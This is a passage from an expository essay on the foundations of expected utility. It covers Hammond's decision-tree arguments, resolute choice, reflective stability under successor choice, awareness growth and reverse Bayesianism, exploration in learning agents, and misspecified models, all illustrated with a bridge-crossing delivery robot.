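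Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derives expected utility and Bayesian updating together from a single set of axioms. Arguments of this kind assume that the agent could have planned for the new information. A sign the robot had never conceived of is not an event in its set of states, so the robot has no earlier plan to be consistent with.

Agents that do not maximize expected utility have trouble keeping to their plans. Suppose a bettor rates bets on Ellsberg's urn by their worst case, and so picks "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Someone else then draws a ball, announces that it is not yellow, and offers to swap the chosen bet for the other. If the bettor updates each prior in the set, the worst-case chance of winning is now 0 for black and 1/3 for red. The bettor therefore accepts the swap and ends up with the bet that looked worse at the start.

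The bettor could refuse and stay with black. But a bettor who had started with a choice between red alone and black alone would have planned on red, and would face the same choice after the same announcement. If both kept to their plans, they would choose differently because of what they would have won on a yellow ball, even though no yellow ball was drawn. The economist Galanis points out that expected utility is compatible with both dynamic consistency and ignoring unrealized events, while other preferences are generally not compatible with both.

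### Hammond's decision trees

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, turned this compatibility into an argument for expected utility. He starts from decision trees instead of preferences. At some branching points the agent chooses, at others chance decides with known odds, and at others the agent learns something about the state. Every path ends in a consequence. A behavior rule names at least one acceptable option at each choice point of each tree. The argument has five premises, which Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, and Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, explain in less technical terms:

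- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite tree that one could build from the given consequences, including trees the agent will never face.
- Consistency: at any choice point, the rule accepts the same options as it would if the rest of the tree were a new problem.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same results achievable, acceptable behavior leads to the same results in both, however differently the trees branch.
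- Continuity: a small change in the odds never abruptly makes an acceptable option unacceptable.
- State independence: if the state has no effect on what the agent receives, it has no effect on the agent's choice.

Hammond derives a complete and transitive ranking from the first three premises. To see how, suppose a robot prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it is offered all three at once, it must accept one, say A. Now consider a decision tree in which the robot can either take B or decline it and then choose between A and C. It would choose C over A, so it never ends up with A, although the same three results were achievable. Whichever option the robot accepts from the three, a tree of this kind produces a conflict.

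The same premises yield the independence axiom. Suppose a cautious robot prefers a certain slow delivery to a 90% chance of a fast one, but prefers a 9% chance of a fast delivery to a 10% chance of a slow one. (If a delivery fails, nothing arrives.) This resembles Allais's example, and no utilities fit both preferences, because the second pair of options is the first pair with every chance of delivery divided by ten. Now suppose the depot cancels the job with probability 0.9 before the robot picks a route. If the job goes ahead, the road gives a certain slow delivery and the bridge gives a 90% chance of a fast one. At the start, the robot therefore faces a choice between a 10% chance of a slow delivery and a 9% chance of a fast one, so consequentialism requires it to choose the bridge. But once the job goes ahead, consistency requires it to choose the road. Only preferences that satisfy independence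 avoid such conflicts in every decision tree.

Without continuity, the ranking need not come from a single utility function. A robot could satisfy the first three premises and still minimize the chance of no delivery, considering speed only to break ties. It would take the road even if the bridge were open with probability 99.9999%. Continuity rules out such a ranking and gives expected utility. State independence then gives subjective probabilities, provided the same consequences are available in every state and the agent ranks at least three of them differently.

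Hammond calls consistency almost a tautology, since an agent partway through a decision problem faces only the rest of it. He defends consequentialism by counting whatever matters to the choice as a consequence, as defenders of the sure-thing principle do with regret. He accepts that this can make consequentialism true by definition, and would rather argue about what should count as a consequence.

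Completeness follows almost directly from the requirement that the rule always name an acceptable option. Anthony DiGiovanni, commenting on Grilo's summary, raised the same "as if" objection that he and Clifton made to dominance arguments: an agent that cannot compare two options and picks one arbitrarily would look indifferent. The objection is partly right, but the premises exclude such an agent's most typical behavior. Suppose the robot can't compare A with B, and still can't when a small bonus is added to A. It would reject plain A if offered A, A with the bonus, and B together. In a tree that offers A with the bonus first, it might decline in order to get B, then find plain A just as acceptable as B and take A.

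### The 2022 restatement

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, rebuilds the argument around regret over mistakes the agent could have foreseen, not bad luck. He uses Savage's example of a man tempted to add a radio to a new car for $93.85 because the sum seems trivial next to the price of the car. The man would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

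Hammond now starts from a family of pairwise comparisons between prospects, with one set for each event the agent might learn. He calls the family prerational if some behavior rule leads, in every finite decision tree, to exactly the results that are not regrettable according to these comparisons. He proves that a family is prerational if and only if each set of comparisons is a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence, and the rankings together satisfy a strict form of the sure-thing principle. If the family also satisfies continuity and a form of state independence, the agent must maximize expected utility and update by Bayes' theorem. This new form of state independence allows different states to have different possible consequences, which removes one objection to Savage's constant acts.

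The argument also leads to a full-support prior, one that gives every state a positive probability. Priors of this kind guarantee admissibility in the complete class theorem. Hammond excludes branches with zero probability from his trees because a choice after such a branch could not affect the overall result. Any option would then be acceptable there and, by consistency, everywhere else.

Hammond assumes a fixed, finite set of states. He sets aside regret that arises because the agent's decision tree left something out, and he leaves trees that grow unexpectedly for later work. This assumption is not a problem for an agent that is learning which of several known models is correct.

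### Consequentialism within a single game

Hammond's premises require the agent to have a rule for every tree, whereas Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, considers a player in one particular game. The player's acts are whole strategies, and the states are the other players' strategies. For each possible belief about the state, the player ranks their own strategies. Perea calls the player a consequentialist about preferences if the ranking of two strategies depends only on the probabilities they give to the consequences. This condition does not guarantee that a utility function over consequences exists.

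His counterexample has three players, who do not all observe one another's moves. For the first player, it reduces to the following table, in which letters stand for consequences and numbers for the utility of each strategy in each state.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | A, −1 | C, 0 | A, 1 | D, 0 |
| Strategy 2 | E, 0 | B, 0 | F, 0 | B, 0 |
| Strategy 3 | G, 0 | G, 0 | H, 0 | H, 0 |

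Consequence A has a utility of −1 in one state and 1 in another. Adding a constant to a state's column changes no choice, but it can't give A a single utility. G must have the same utility in states 1 and 2, H in states 3 and 4, and B in states 2 and 4, so every column has to shift by the same amount. The player is still a consequentialist about preferences, because that requirement applies only when two different beliefs give the same probabilities of consequences for both strategies being compared. This never happens here, because the probabilities of any two strategies' consequences determine the probabilities of all four states.

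Under Hammond's premises this could not happen, because other trees would include the missing comparisons between A and the rest. An agent that faces only one problem and cares only about consequences may therefore have no utility function over them.

Perea also gives conditions under which the gap closes. He assumes that some table of utilities like the one above represents the player's preferences, and that no strategy weakly dominates another. Any one of three conditions is then enough: the player has only two strategies, everyone observes all past moves, or there are only two players and both remember their own moves and observations. A robot that works alone and has a perfect memory meets the last condition if we count the environment as the second player.

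### Choosing a successor

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, posted in April 2026, proves a similar conclusion from two axioms. Its agents choose among lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. An agent faces an ordered list of lotteries, one for each action, and may randomize.

The first axiom, consequentialism, requires the agent's choice to depend only on that list. This is very permissive, since even an agent that always takes the first action satisfies it.

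The second axiom, reflective stability, concerns a leader appointing a successor. The successor will face one of several scenarios, with known probabilities that don't depend on who is appointed. If a candidate would produce the same outcome probabilities as the leader in every scenario, the leader's choice must lead to the same overall outcome probabilities as appointing that candidate. An agent that always takes the first action violates this axiom, because it appoints the first candidate on the list even if the one who behaves like the leader is second.

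The cautious robot fails as well. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its successor will have to choose between a certain slow delivery and a 90% chance of a fast one, and that otherwise the successor will have nothing to deliver. Appointing a cautious successor would give a 10% chance of a slow delivery, and appointing a bold one would give a 9% chance of a fast delivery. The cautious robot prefers the 9% chance of a fast one, so it appoints the bold successor rather than one like itself.

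The proof looks at the changes in the odds that the leader could have made but turned down:

1. The leader never turns down a change in one scenario and the exact opposite change in another. If it did, one could construct two appointment problems with the same list of lotteries, but with the right candidate first on one list and second on the other. By the first axiom the leader responds to both lists in the same way, so it gets one of them wrong.
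2. The changes it turns down form a convex set. By step 1, this set does not overlap with the set of their opposites.
3. A flat surface therefore separates the two sets, as in the proof of the complete class theorem. The direction perpendicular to the surface assigns a number to each outcome, which is its utility, and the leader always picks a lottery with the highest expected utility.
4. If several lotteries tie, the same reasoning within the surface gives a second utility function, then a third, until only one lottery is left.

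The essay also proves the converse, that agents of this kind are reflectively stable. Because of step 4, the essay's expected-utility maximizers include the robot that considers speed only to break ties. Hammond needed to assume continuity to exclude that robot.

The setup resembles what a learning system does when it modifies itself or trains a replacement. The argument needs no bookmaker and doesn't assume that the agent is optimizing anything. But it takes the probabilities of outcomes as known, and the essay acknowledges that real agents have to work out the lotteries for themselves. A robot and its successor may have learned different models of the bridge, and would then disagree about whether they produce the same outcomes. So the theorem supports maximizing expected utility for given probabilities, but doesn't show that an agent should assign probabilities to the models it is unsure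 about, or how it should revise them.

### Sticking to the plan

An agent that violates independence can make a sequence of choices that is worse than another available sequence. If the cautious robot foresees that it will take the road, it may pay a small fee at the start to have the depot lock it into taking the bridge. Taking the bridge without paying would have given it the same chance of a fast delivery and saved the fee.

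The standard reply is that the robot should make its plan and stick to it, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, also rejected the premise that only the rest of the tree matters. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, report Machina's view that a risk the agent has already borne is used up but not irrelevant. If the cautious robot faced a 90% chance of cancellation and the cancellation did not happen, it can then treat that past risk as a reason to choose differently from a robot that never faced it.

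Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. When the coin favors Abigail, she doesn't want to toss again, although she has the same options as before. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, replies that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from her getting it unfairly, so the mother can ignore the past and still want to stop.

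This reply creates a difficulty for the dynamic arguments. *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* points out that these arguments need the same outcome to occur at several places in a decision tree. Such trees may be impossible if an outcome includes everything the agent cares about and the agent cares about how it got there. The essay suggests arguing first about agents that care only about something simple, such as money, and then inferring that the same rule holds for all agents because it is the simplest one that fits. A robot whose designer gave it utilities for fast, slow and failed deliveries is an agent of this kind, so the trees are possible for it and the objection has little force. The objection remains serious for agents with values like the mother's.

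Gustafsson also distinguishes several meanings of resolute choice and rejects them all as answers to these arguments. Suppose the cautious robot planned to take the bridge but, now that the job has gone ahead, prefers the road.

- It could follow the plan against its present preference. But that preference already takes account of everything it cares about, so acting against it would be irrational.
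- It could change its preference when it makes the plan. That amounts to admitting that the original preference was at fault.
- It could make itself unable to deviate, like Odysseus tied to the mast. That is an extra option, which the original problem did not include. If the option costs enough, the robot will reject it and be back where it started.
- It could come to value sticking to its plans. Gustafsson thinks that having once adopted a plan gives no reason to follow it when the reasons for adopting it no longer apply.
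- It could follow the plan only when it has no preference against doing so. This doesn't help the cautious robot, which prefers the road.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues instead that if an agent values certain patterns of risk in their own right, we cannot show that its choices over time are irrational by its own standards. Gul and Lantto take a less radical position, replacing Hammond's consistency premise with weaker conditions. One of them requires that if "drive if it rains, bike if it's sunny" and "take the bus if it rains, walk if it's sunny" are both optimal, then so is "drive if it rains, walk if it's sunny". For an agent whose plans maximize a continuous ranking that favors better odds, this condition is equivalent to betweenness, which means that an agent indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of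 the two. Betweenness permits many of the choices that expected utility forbids.

Gustafsson's answers are convincing for an agent that reconsiders at every step. They are weaker for software, because a designer can install a fixed policy, and often has to decide which one to install. A designer who prefers the 9% chance of a fast delivery could install the bridge policy, and the robot would not later depart from it. The dynamic arguments then give the designer no reason to satisfy independence. The complete class theorem does not provide one either, because it assumes expected utility for known chances. The designer would have to accept independence, or Savage's sure-thing principle, as reasonable in itself. The dynamic arguments do apply in full to a robot that replans every morning with its latest model, as long as it could have planned for the kind of information it receives.

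## Check whether the set of states stays fixed

Savage's theorem, the complete class theorem and Hammond's argument all assume a fixed list of states. The list describes what Savage called a small world, such as the robot's table, as opposed to the grand world, which is the full description of everything that could matter to the agent. What these results justify depends on how well the small world represents the grand one, and on what happens when the agent has to replace the small world.

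### Coarse states and coarse consequences

A small-world state is a group of grand-world states that the agent does not tell apart. "Open" covers all days when the bridge is open, such as quiet days and windy ones. Consequences are just as coarse. "Fast delivery" covers deliveries whether the customer is home or out, and its utility of 10 is an average over the two cases.

The inferred probabilities can be wrong when that average differs from state to state. Suppose a delivery is worth something only if the customer is at home, which happens on 90% of days when the bridge is open and 50% of days when it is closed. The robot gives each state a probability of 0.5. A bet that yields fast delivery if the bridge is open then has a 0.45 chance of being worth anything, and the same bet on "closed" has a 0.25 chance. An observer who treats "fast delivery" as a single consequence will conclude that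 the robot gives "open" a probability of 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64. The robot's choices can satisfy all of Savage's postulates in this small world, and the theorem still yields the wrong probability. The two robots that made identical choices had the same problem, but there one robot had unusual utilities, whereas here a coarse description is enough to cause it.

Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, notes that Savage's formal model can handle coarse consequences, since it needs only two, but not coarse states. A learning agent changes its lists of both states and consequences. When it does so because it has conceived of something new, philosophers and economists call the change awareness growth.

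### What an agent can discover

Dietrich's example is a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. If he has never thought of a tsunami, his list of states is incomplete, and once he thinks of one he has to find probability for something that had none. If he has thought of a tsunami but not of the direction it might come from, his list is complete but too coarse, and once he considers the direction he has to divide a probability he already assigned.

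*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) treats new acts and new consequences in the same framework by defining states in terms of acts and consequences. Each state assigns one consequence to every act, so it leaves no uncertainty about what any act leads to. The delivery robot has two acts and three consequences, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 conceivable states. It believes that the road always leads to a slow delivery and that the bridge leads to a fast one or none, so it assigns probability zero to seven of the nine states. The other two are "open" and "closed".

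If the robot discovers a fourth consequence, such as sliding into the river, the number of conceivable states rises to 16, including the old nine. If it discovers a ferry, each of the old nine states splits into three, because the ferry might yield any of the three consequences. The robot can also discover that a known act can lead to a known consequence, for instance that traffic can make the bridge slow. This adds no conceivable state, but the robot must now assign positive probability to a state that had zero. Karni and Vierø's example is the French hospitals in Panama that stood the legs of beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The doctors knew about yellow fever and about the bowls, but did not conceive that mosquitoes breeding in the bowls were spreading the disease.

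Bayes' theorem handles none of these discoveries, since it only removes possibilities and rescales the rest.

### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø's rule is called reverse Bayesianism because it runs Bayesian updating backwards. When a new state takes some probability, the probabilities of the old states shrink but keep the same ratios to one another. If the agent later rules out the new state, Bayes' theorem restores the original probabilities.

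Suppose the robot gives "open" a probability of 0.7 and "closed" 0.3. The bridge has an expected utility of 7 and the road 6, so it takes the bridge. It then conceives of a third state, in which the bridge is open but covered in ice. Crossing an iced bridge is worth −20, and the road is still worth 6. If the robot gives ice a probability of q, the rule sets "open" at 0.7(1 − q) and "closed" at 0.3(1 − q), and the bridge is worth

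7(1 − q) − 20q = 7 − 27q.

This falls below 6 when q exceeds 1/27, or about 3.7%. At q = 0.01 the bridge is worth 6.73, so the robot still takes it. At q = 0.1 the bridge is worth 4.3, so the robot takes the road. Both values keep the ratio at 7 to 3, so the rule does not determine which route the robot should take.

The derivation explains why. Karni and Vierø assume that the agent maximizes expected utility before and after the discovery, that the discovery does not change its ranking of lotteries over old consequences, and that two acts which differ only on old states keep their ranking. Before the robot thought of ice, it was indifferent between a bet worth 3 if the bridge is open and a bet worth 7 if it is closed, since both have an expected value of 2.1. If both bets pay the same on ice, the robot must remain indifferent after the discovery, so the ratio of the probability of open to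 that of closed stays at 7 to 3. But the bridge and the road do not pay the same on ice, so the third assumption does not apply to the robot's choice between them. That assumption also closely resembles the sure-thing principle, and someone who accepts Ellsberg's choices has little reason to grant it.

Karni and Vierø reply that the gap is no worse than one that Bayesians already accept, since Savage's theory does not determine the prior either. The comparison is fair up to a point, but an ordinary Bayesian chooses a prior once and then updates it on evidence, whereas an agent that keeps discovering new states has to choose part of a new prior each time. It may also have to act on that choice before it has any evidence about the new state.

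The usual arguments for updating give limited help. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, says that epistemologists have a well-developed and well-supported account of how to respond to new evidence, but no satisfactory account of how to respond to new possibilities. The argument from dynamic consistency does not apply, because the robot had no plan for ice. Betting arguments have a different problem. Before the robot has heard of ice, it would pay 10 for a ticket worth 10 if the bridge is either open or closed in the old sense, because it is certain that one of these holds. Once it has heard of ice, with q = 0.1, it would sell the ticket for 9. A dealer can therefore sell it the ticket, mention ice, and buy the ticket back, so the robot loses 1 for certain even though it kept its ratios. Betting arguments normally exclude dealers who know more than the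 agent, so this loss does not show that the robot is irrational. But without such dealers, nobody can exploit its lack of awareness.

Adding a state can also make a dominated rule undominated. With two states, following the sensor dominated tossing a coin to choose between the bridge and the road. Suppose the sensor always reads "open" when the bridge is iced. On ice, following the sensor is then worth −20, while tossing the coin averages −7, and no mixture of the robot's other rules dominates the coin toss. If the states "open", "closed" and "iced" have probabilities of 0.78, 0.13 and 0.09, all four deterministic rules and the coin toss tie at 6. The complete class theorem still holds, but which rules are dominated depends on which states are listed.

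### Savage's theorem with changing states

Dietrich extends Savage's theorem itself to agents whose awareness changes. He describes a family of contexts, each with its own states, consequences and preferences. From an outside observer's point of view, each state that the agent conceives of is a set of finer, objective states, and some objective states may be missing altogether. Six axioms modeled on Savage's then hold within and across contexts. Preferences satisfy them exactly when the agent maximizes expected utility in every context and follows three rules as the context changes:

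- The utilities of consequences that the agent already conceived of change at most in their unit and zero point.
- The probabilities of events that it already conceived of, in the same terms, change in proportion to one another.
- Enough events, such as results of coin tosses, have the same probability in every context, and these events can be as improbable as one likes.

If there is only one context, the first two rules hold trivially and the third becomes Savage's requirement that there be arbitrarily small events. Savage's theorem is therefore the special case in which awareness never changes.

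The second rule comes mainly from a stronger sure-thing principle. In Savage's version, the agent's preference between two acts doesn't depend on the results they share. Dietrich's version adds that the preference doesn't depend on how the agent describes the states where the acts have the same results. If two acts differ only when it rains, for example, it doesn't matter how many kinds of dry day the agent distinguishes.

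Under Dietrich's axioms, the agent also no longer needs infinitely many states at any one time, as long as it could refine its states. For instance, adding three throws of a die to the description of each state divides the world into 216 events of equal probability. A robot with a finite model can satisfy this condition, although there must still be infinitely many objective states behind its model.

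However, the rules allow a good deal of instability. In one of Dietrich's examples, someone thinks a war between two countries is likely, but thinks it unlikely that the first will attack the second and unlikely that the second will attack the first. The axioms permit this if the person thinks in terms of war at one time and in terms of who attacks later. Suppose the robot replaces "closed" with "closed for repairs" and "closed by flooding", and finds these so plausible that it gives them a total probability of 0.5, up from 0.3. The robot still conceives of only "open" in the same terms as before, so the second rule has no ratio to preserve. The bridge's expected utility drops from 7 to 5 and the robot switches to the road, without having learned anything about the bridge. Karni and Vierø's theorem on new acts is stricter. Under it, the probabilities of a state's parts must add up to the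 state's old probability, so "open" would stay at 0.7. Dietrich considers a similar requirement, but his axioms do not imply it.

So the preference route still works in a limited form when an agent's awareness grows. At each stage, an agent with suitable preferences maximizes expected utility over the states it is aware of. The theorem connects one stage to the next only where the agent's old and new concepts overlap.

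### When the ratios should change

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that keeping the ratios is sometimes wrong, at least under the general form of the rule that Bradley endorses. She also argues that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right results. Two cases with the robot illustrate the problem.

In the first, the robot hears that one of the city's bridges is closed. It thinks there is one stone bridge and one steel bridge, and gives each a probability of 1/2 of being the closed one. Then it realizes there is a second steel bridge. If it has no reason to suspect one bridge more than another, it should now give each a probability of 1/3. The odds that the closed bridge is stone rather than steel have gone from 1:1 to 1:2.

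In the second, the robot gives "open" a prior probability of 0.7 and then sees no traffic near the bridge. It thinks that this always happens when the bridge is closed, and on 5% of days when it is open. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of "open" falls to about 0.10. Then, without observing anything new, the robot thinks of another explanation for the lack of traffic, which is that it could be a public holiday. Holidays make up a tenth of all days, whether the bridge is open or closed, and nobody drives on them. The robot now gives an open bridge a 14.5% chance of having no traffic, and the probability of "open" rises to about 0.25. This makes "closed" about three times as probable as "open", down from 8.6 times.

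A defender of the rule can point out that some ratios stay the same. The two bridges the robot already knew, stone and steel, are still equally likely to be the closed one, and "closed on an ordinary day" is still 8.6 times as probable as "open on an ordinary day". The rule therefore works if the robot's old states correspond to these narrower states, but not if they correspond to the wider ones. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) similarly separates revising what the agent is aware of from then extending its beliefs to the result. Roussos argues from Mahtani's cases that we need a theory of the first stage before we can define a rule for the second.

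Mahtani concludes that the right answer depends on the attitudes that agents are disposed to have toward propositions they are not yet aware of. These dispositions may be hard to establish in a person, but a robot's designer can sometimes find out how its model would have classified a case it had never encountered. If the model classifies the bridge as open whenever the barrier is up, "open" already covered holidays, and the old ratio should not be preserved. If it classifies the bridge as open only when cars are crossing, the model needs a new state. A learned model may have no variable that clearly corresponds to either condition, and then the rule does not yet determine which numbers to preserve.

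### Leaving room for the unknown

An agent that has made discoveries before can expect to make more. In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014), Karni and Vierø represent this expectation by adding a consequence called "none of the above". The robot has two acts, so adding this fourth consequence increases its conceivable states from nine to 16. It can fully describe only the original nine, but it can still assign a probability to the other seven.

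It also needs a utility for the unknown. Karni and Vierø derive one from preferences over acts that yield "whatever new thing turns up", but only in states where something new turns up, since nobody could keep that promise in the others. A low utility represents fear of the unknown and a high one excitement about it. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.05 to something unforeseen happening on the bridge, and keeps "open" and "closed" at 7 to 3. The bridge is then worth 0.95 × 7 + 0.05u, where u is the utility of the unknown. This exceeds 6 if u is above −13. A robot fearful enough to have a u below −13 would therefore have avoided the iced bridge even before it had thought of ice.

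Suppose the robot discovers ice and gives it a probability of 0.03, which can come from the unknown or from the old states. If the robot thinks less is now left to discover, it may take all 0.03 from the unknown, which falls to 0.02, and leave "open" and "closed" at 0.665 and 0.285. If it thinks as much remains to be discovered as before, the unknown stays at 0.05 and the old states fall to 0.644 and 0.276. Both responses keep the ratio of "open" to "closed" at 7 to 3. Karni and Vierø's axioms permit both, as well as an increased sense of ignorance. For a robot that values the unknown at 0, the bridge is worth 6.05 in the first case and 5.84 in the second, so the robot chooses different routes in the two cases.

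Statisticians face a similar problem when they sample species, because the next animal may belong to a kind that nobody has seen. Karni and Vierø report Augustus De Morgan's rule, which gives a new kind a probability of 1/(N + t + 1) after N observations of t known kinds. If the robot has seen the bridge only open or closed, t is 2. A robot that used this rule and gave an unknown state the same value as ice, −20, would prefer the bridge only after more than 24 observations. An advantage of the rule is that the robot becomes less cautious as it gains experience. But the rule assumes that the past observations and the next one come from the same process, which is doubtful on the first night of frost.

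Karni and Vierø apply the same device to small worlds. A robot may know that bridges ice over and still have left ice out of today's table. "None of the above" can then stand for anything the robot forgot or chose to ignore, so it can make some allowance for having defined its small world badly.

A common objection to such catch-all hypotheses is that they make no predictions. To update on frost on the barrier, the robot needs the probability of frost given that something unforeseen is happening, and it has no basis for assigning one. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends orthodox Bayesianism against the charge that it needs defective catch-alls. It treats awareness growth as an increase in the agent's ability to tell possibilities apart, so the agent refines possibilities that its beliefs already covered. This fits the ice case well, because a robot with a catch-all already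 allowed for ice under a vaguer description. It fits the holiday case less well if refining must leave old probabilities unchanged, because the robot would then have to keep the probability of "open" at 0.10. A designer could also avoid catch-alls by including every computable world, as AIXI does, but then dominance would no longer rule anything out.

### Learning agents that make discoveries

A probability of discovery is more useful to an agent that can explore. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study an agent that knows only some of its possible actions. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which the probabilities of the next condition and reward depend only on the present condition and action. They add one action, "explore", which may reveal an action the agent did not know about. The agent knows how likely this is on each attempt.

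Whether the agent can learn to do well depends on how fast that chance shrinks. Suppose the road is worth 6 a day and the robot knows that some undiscovered route is worth 9. In Halpern and colleagues' example, the chance of success on attempt t, if all earlier ones failed, is 1/(t + 1)². The first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with 1/9 and the third with 1/16. The probability that the first t attempts all fail is

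(t + 2) / (2(t + 1)),

which is 3/4, then 2/3, then 5/8, and never falls to 1/2. However long the robot searches, it is more likely than not to miss the better route. Even if it lost nothing by searching, it could not expect more than 7.5 a day in the long run.

If the chance of success on attempt t is 1/(t + 1) instead, the probability that the first t attempts all fail is 1/(t + 1), so 99 attempts are enough for a 99% chance of success. More generally, if an agent has one action left to find and the sum of these chances over all attempts is infinite, an algorithm that Halpern and colleagues call URMAX eventually comes close to the best possible average reward, with as high a probability as the designer likes. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can do this in every process that fits what the agent knows. Learning is possible in polynomial time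 when the sum grows like the logarithm of the number of attempts, but can require exponential time when it grows like the logarithm of that logarithm.

URMAX doesn't require the number of actions or states in advance. It treats every action it hasn't tried often enough as if it earned the highest possible reward, and it stops exploring in a state once the chances of discovering a new action there add up to a set total. When the space of possible actions is finite and the agent samples it at random, as with the controls of a helicopter, the chance of discovery stays constant, so the sum grows without limit.

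Two premises limit how far this guarantee applies to the iced bridge. The agent must know the chances of discovery, which are no easier to know than the probability of ice. The guarantee also compares the agent with what a policy could earn from the worst starting condition. If the robot can fall into the river and stay there earning nothing, that figure is zero and any behavior meets the standard. An agent that treats untried actions as excellent is then unsuitable for driving the robot, because it may try a crossing that ends in the river.

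In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) consider the opposite case, in which the agent knows its actions but not all the conditions it may end up in. They cite reverse Bayesianism and a 2020 experimental study by Christoph Becker and colleagues on how people's beliefs respond to unforeseen events. Such experiments test whether people keep their probability ratios, not whether an agent ought to. The paper's own rule sets values instead of probabilities. When the agent reaches a condition it has never conceived of, it gives that condition the average of its value estimates for the known ones and learns from there.

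They prove a bound on the agent's total regret compared with the best policy for the full set of conditions. With S conditions, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, the regret is at most of the order of

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T,

ignoring logarithms. The total grows roughly with the square root of T, so the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero. The last term is the price of not knowing the conditions in advance, since the bound for the original algorithm, which knows them, has only the first two. Zhu and colleagues describe their bound as comparable with the best existing ones, but the price is small only when there are at least as many actions as steps times conditions. With 10 steps, 50 conditions and 4 actions, the last term is about 11 times the first, leaving out constants and logarithms.

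The proof assumes that, with high probability, no condition the agent has yet to find is better than the average known one. It needs this because the algorithm chooses actions by optimistic estimates, and if it gave a very good condition too low a starting value, it might never return to correct the estimate. Zhu and colleagues call this assumption the homeland condition, comparing the agent to a spacecraft leaving its home planet. The assumption is plausible for a robot that starts in a well-kept depot, but much less so for one that starts in a poor part of its world and has to find something better.

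A second, even stronger assumption is that every action has some chance of leading directly from any state to any other. For 10,000 episodes of 10 steps and a permitted failure rate of 5%, that chance must be at least 0.41%, so there can be at most 244 states. The agent then almost certainly meets every state within the first 100 episodes, and no mistake can trap it. An iced bridge does not violate the homeland condition, because it is worse than average. The robot would overrate it at first, drive onto it, and learn. This is acceptable if every episode begins with an intact robot.

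Both results show that a particular method does well in worlds of a certain kind, and somebody has to know that the actual world is of that kind. Neither result is an argument for maximizing expected utility using the agent's own probabilities.

### Deriving the states from preferences

If the trouble comes from a list of states supplied in advance, one remedy is to derive the states from the agent's preferences. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021) starts from preferences over simple programs, such as "if the sign reads open, take the bridge, else take the road". A program combines basic choices with tests, which are true-or-false statements. If the agent's preferences over programs satisfy certain axioms, then there are a set of states, a set of consequences, a probability and a utility function for which the agent prefers one program to another exactly when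 the first has higher expected utility.

Blume and colleagues replace independence with an axiom called cancellation. For example, the reverse of the program above takes the road if the sign reads open and the bridge otherwise. Whatever the sign reads, one of these two programs takes the bridge and the other takes the road. Under cancellation, the agent therefore cannot prefer the original program to always taking the bridge and also prefer the reverse to always taking the road.

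This approach has advantages for a learning agent. The robot has to rank only programs it could run, so it doesn't have to evaluate a fast delivery over a closed bridge. The tests can come from its own model instead of an observer's. The robot may also treat two descriptions of one event as different events, which allows for agents that have not worked out all the consequences of their beliefs.

The states are not unique, though. Blume and colleagues cite a general result by Grabiszewski, who added a fourth state to make Ellsberg's choices consistent with expected utility. If an agent's preferences in a finite problem are complete and transitive, and never favor an option whose result is worse in every state, then they maximize expected utility over some larger set of states. An observer who may pick the states after seeing the preferences can therefore fit almost any orderly preferences.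 Expected utility is a real constraint only if something other than the preferences limits the states, such as the predictions of the agent's learned model.

The theorem does not remove the fixed list either. The basic tests and choices form a finite vocabulary, so the derived states cannot include a distinction that the agent has no way to express. A robot with no test for ice has no program that refers to ice. Blume and colleagues suggest that adding tests could represent a change in how an agent sees the world, but they do not develop the idea. The new vocabulary would come with new preferences, and applying the theorem again would produce new states and probabilities, but the robot would still have to decide for itself whether the probability of ice is above or below 1/27.

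## Check whether any of the agent's models fits the world

A robot may consider everything that can happen on a bridge and still be wrong about how often each thing happens. Data will not fully correct the error if none of the robot's models matches the true world, in which case its model class is called misspecified. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) surveys the theory of agents with misspecified model classes, which comes mainly from statistics and economics.

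### Belief gathers on the closest model

Suppose the robot has the same two models as before, one in which the bridge is open on 80% of days and one in which it is open on 20%, and reads each day's status on a public notice. The bridge is actually open on 55% of days. Each open day multiplies the odds on the 80% model by 4, and each closed day divides them by 4. After 40 days, 22 of them open, the odds are 4⁴ = 256 to 1 in favor of the 80% model. The robot therefore values the bridge at nearly 8 and takes it every day, for an average of 5.5, when the road would have given it 6.

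The usual measure of how far a model is from the truth is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x)/q(x)), summed over all observations x,

where p(x) is the true probability of x and q(x) is the model's. It is zero only if the two agree everywhere. Here it is 0.16 for the 80% model and 0.30 for the 20% model. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, start from a theorem that Berk proved in 1966: as data accumulate, a Bayesian's belief gathers on the models with the lowest divergence.

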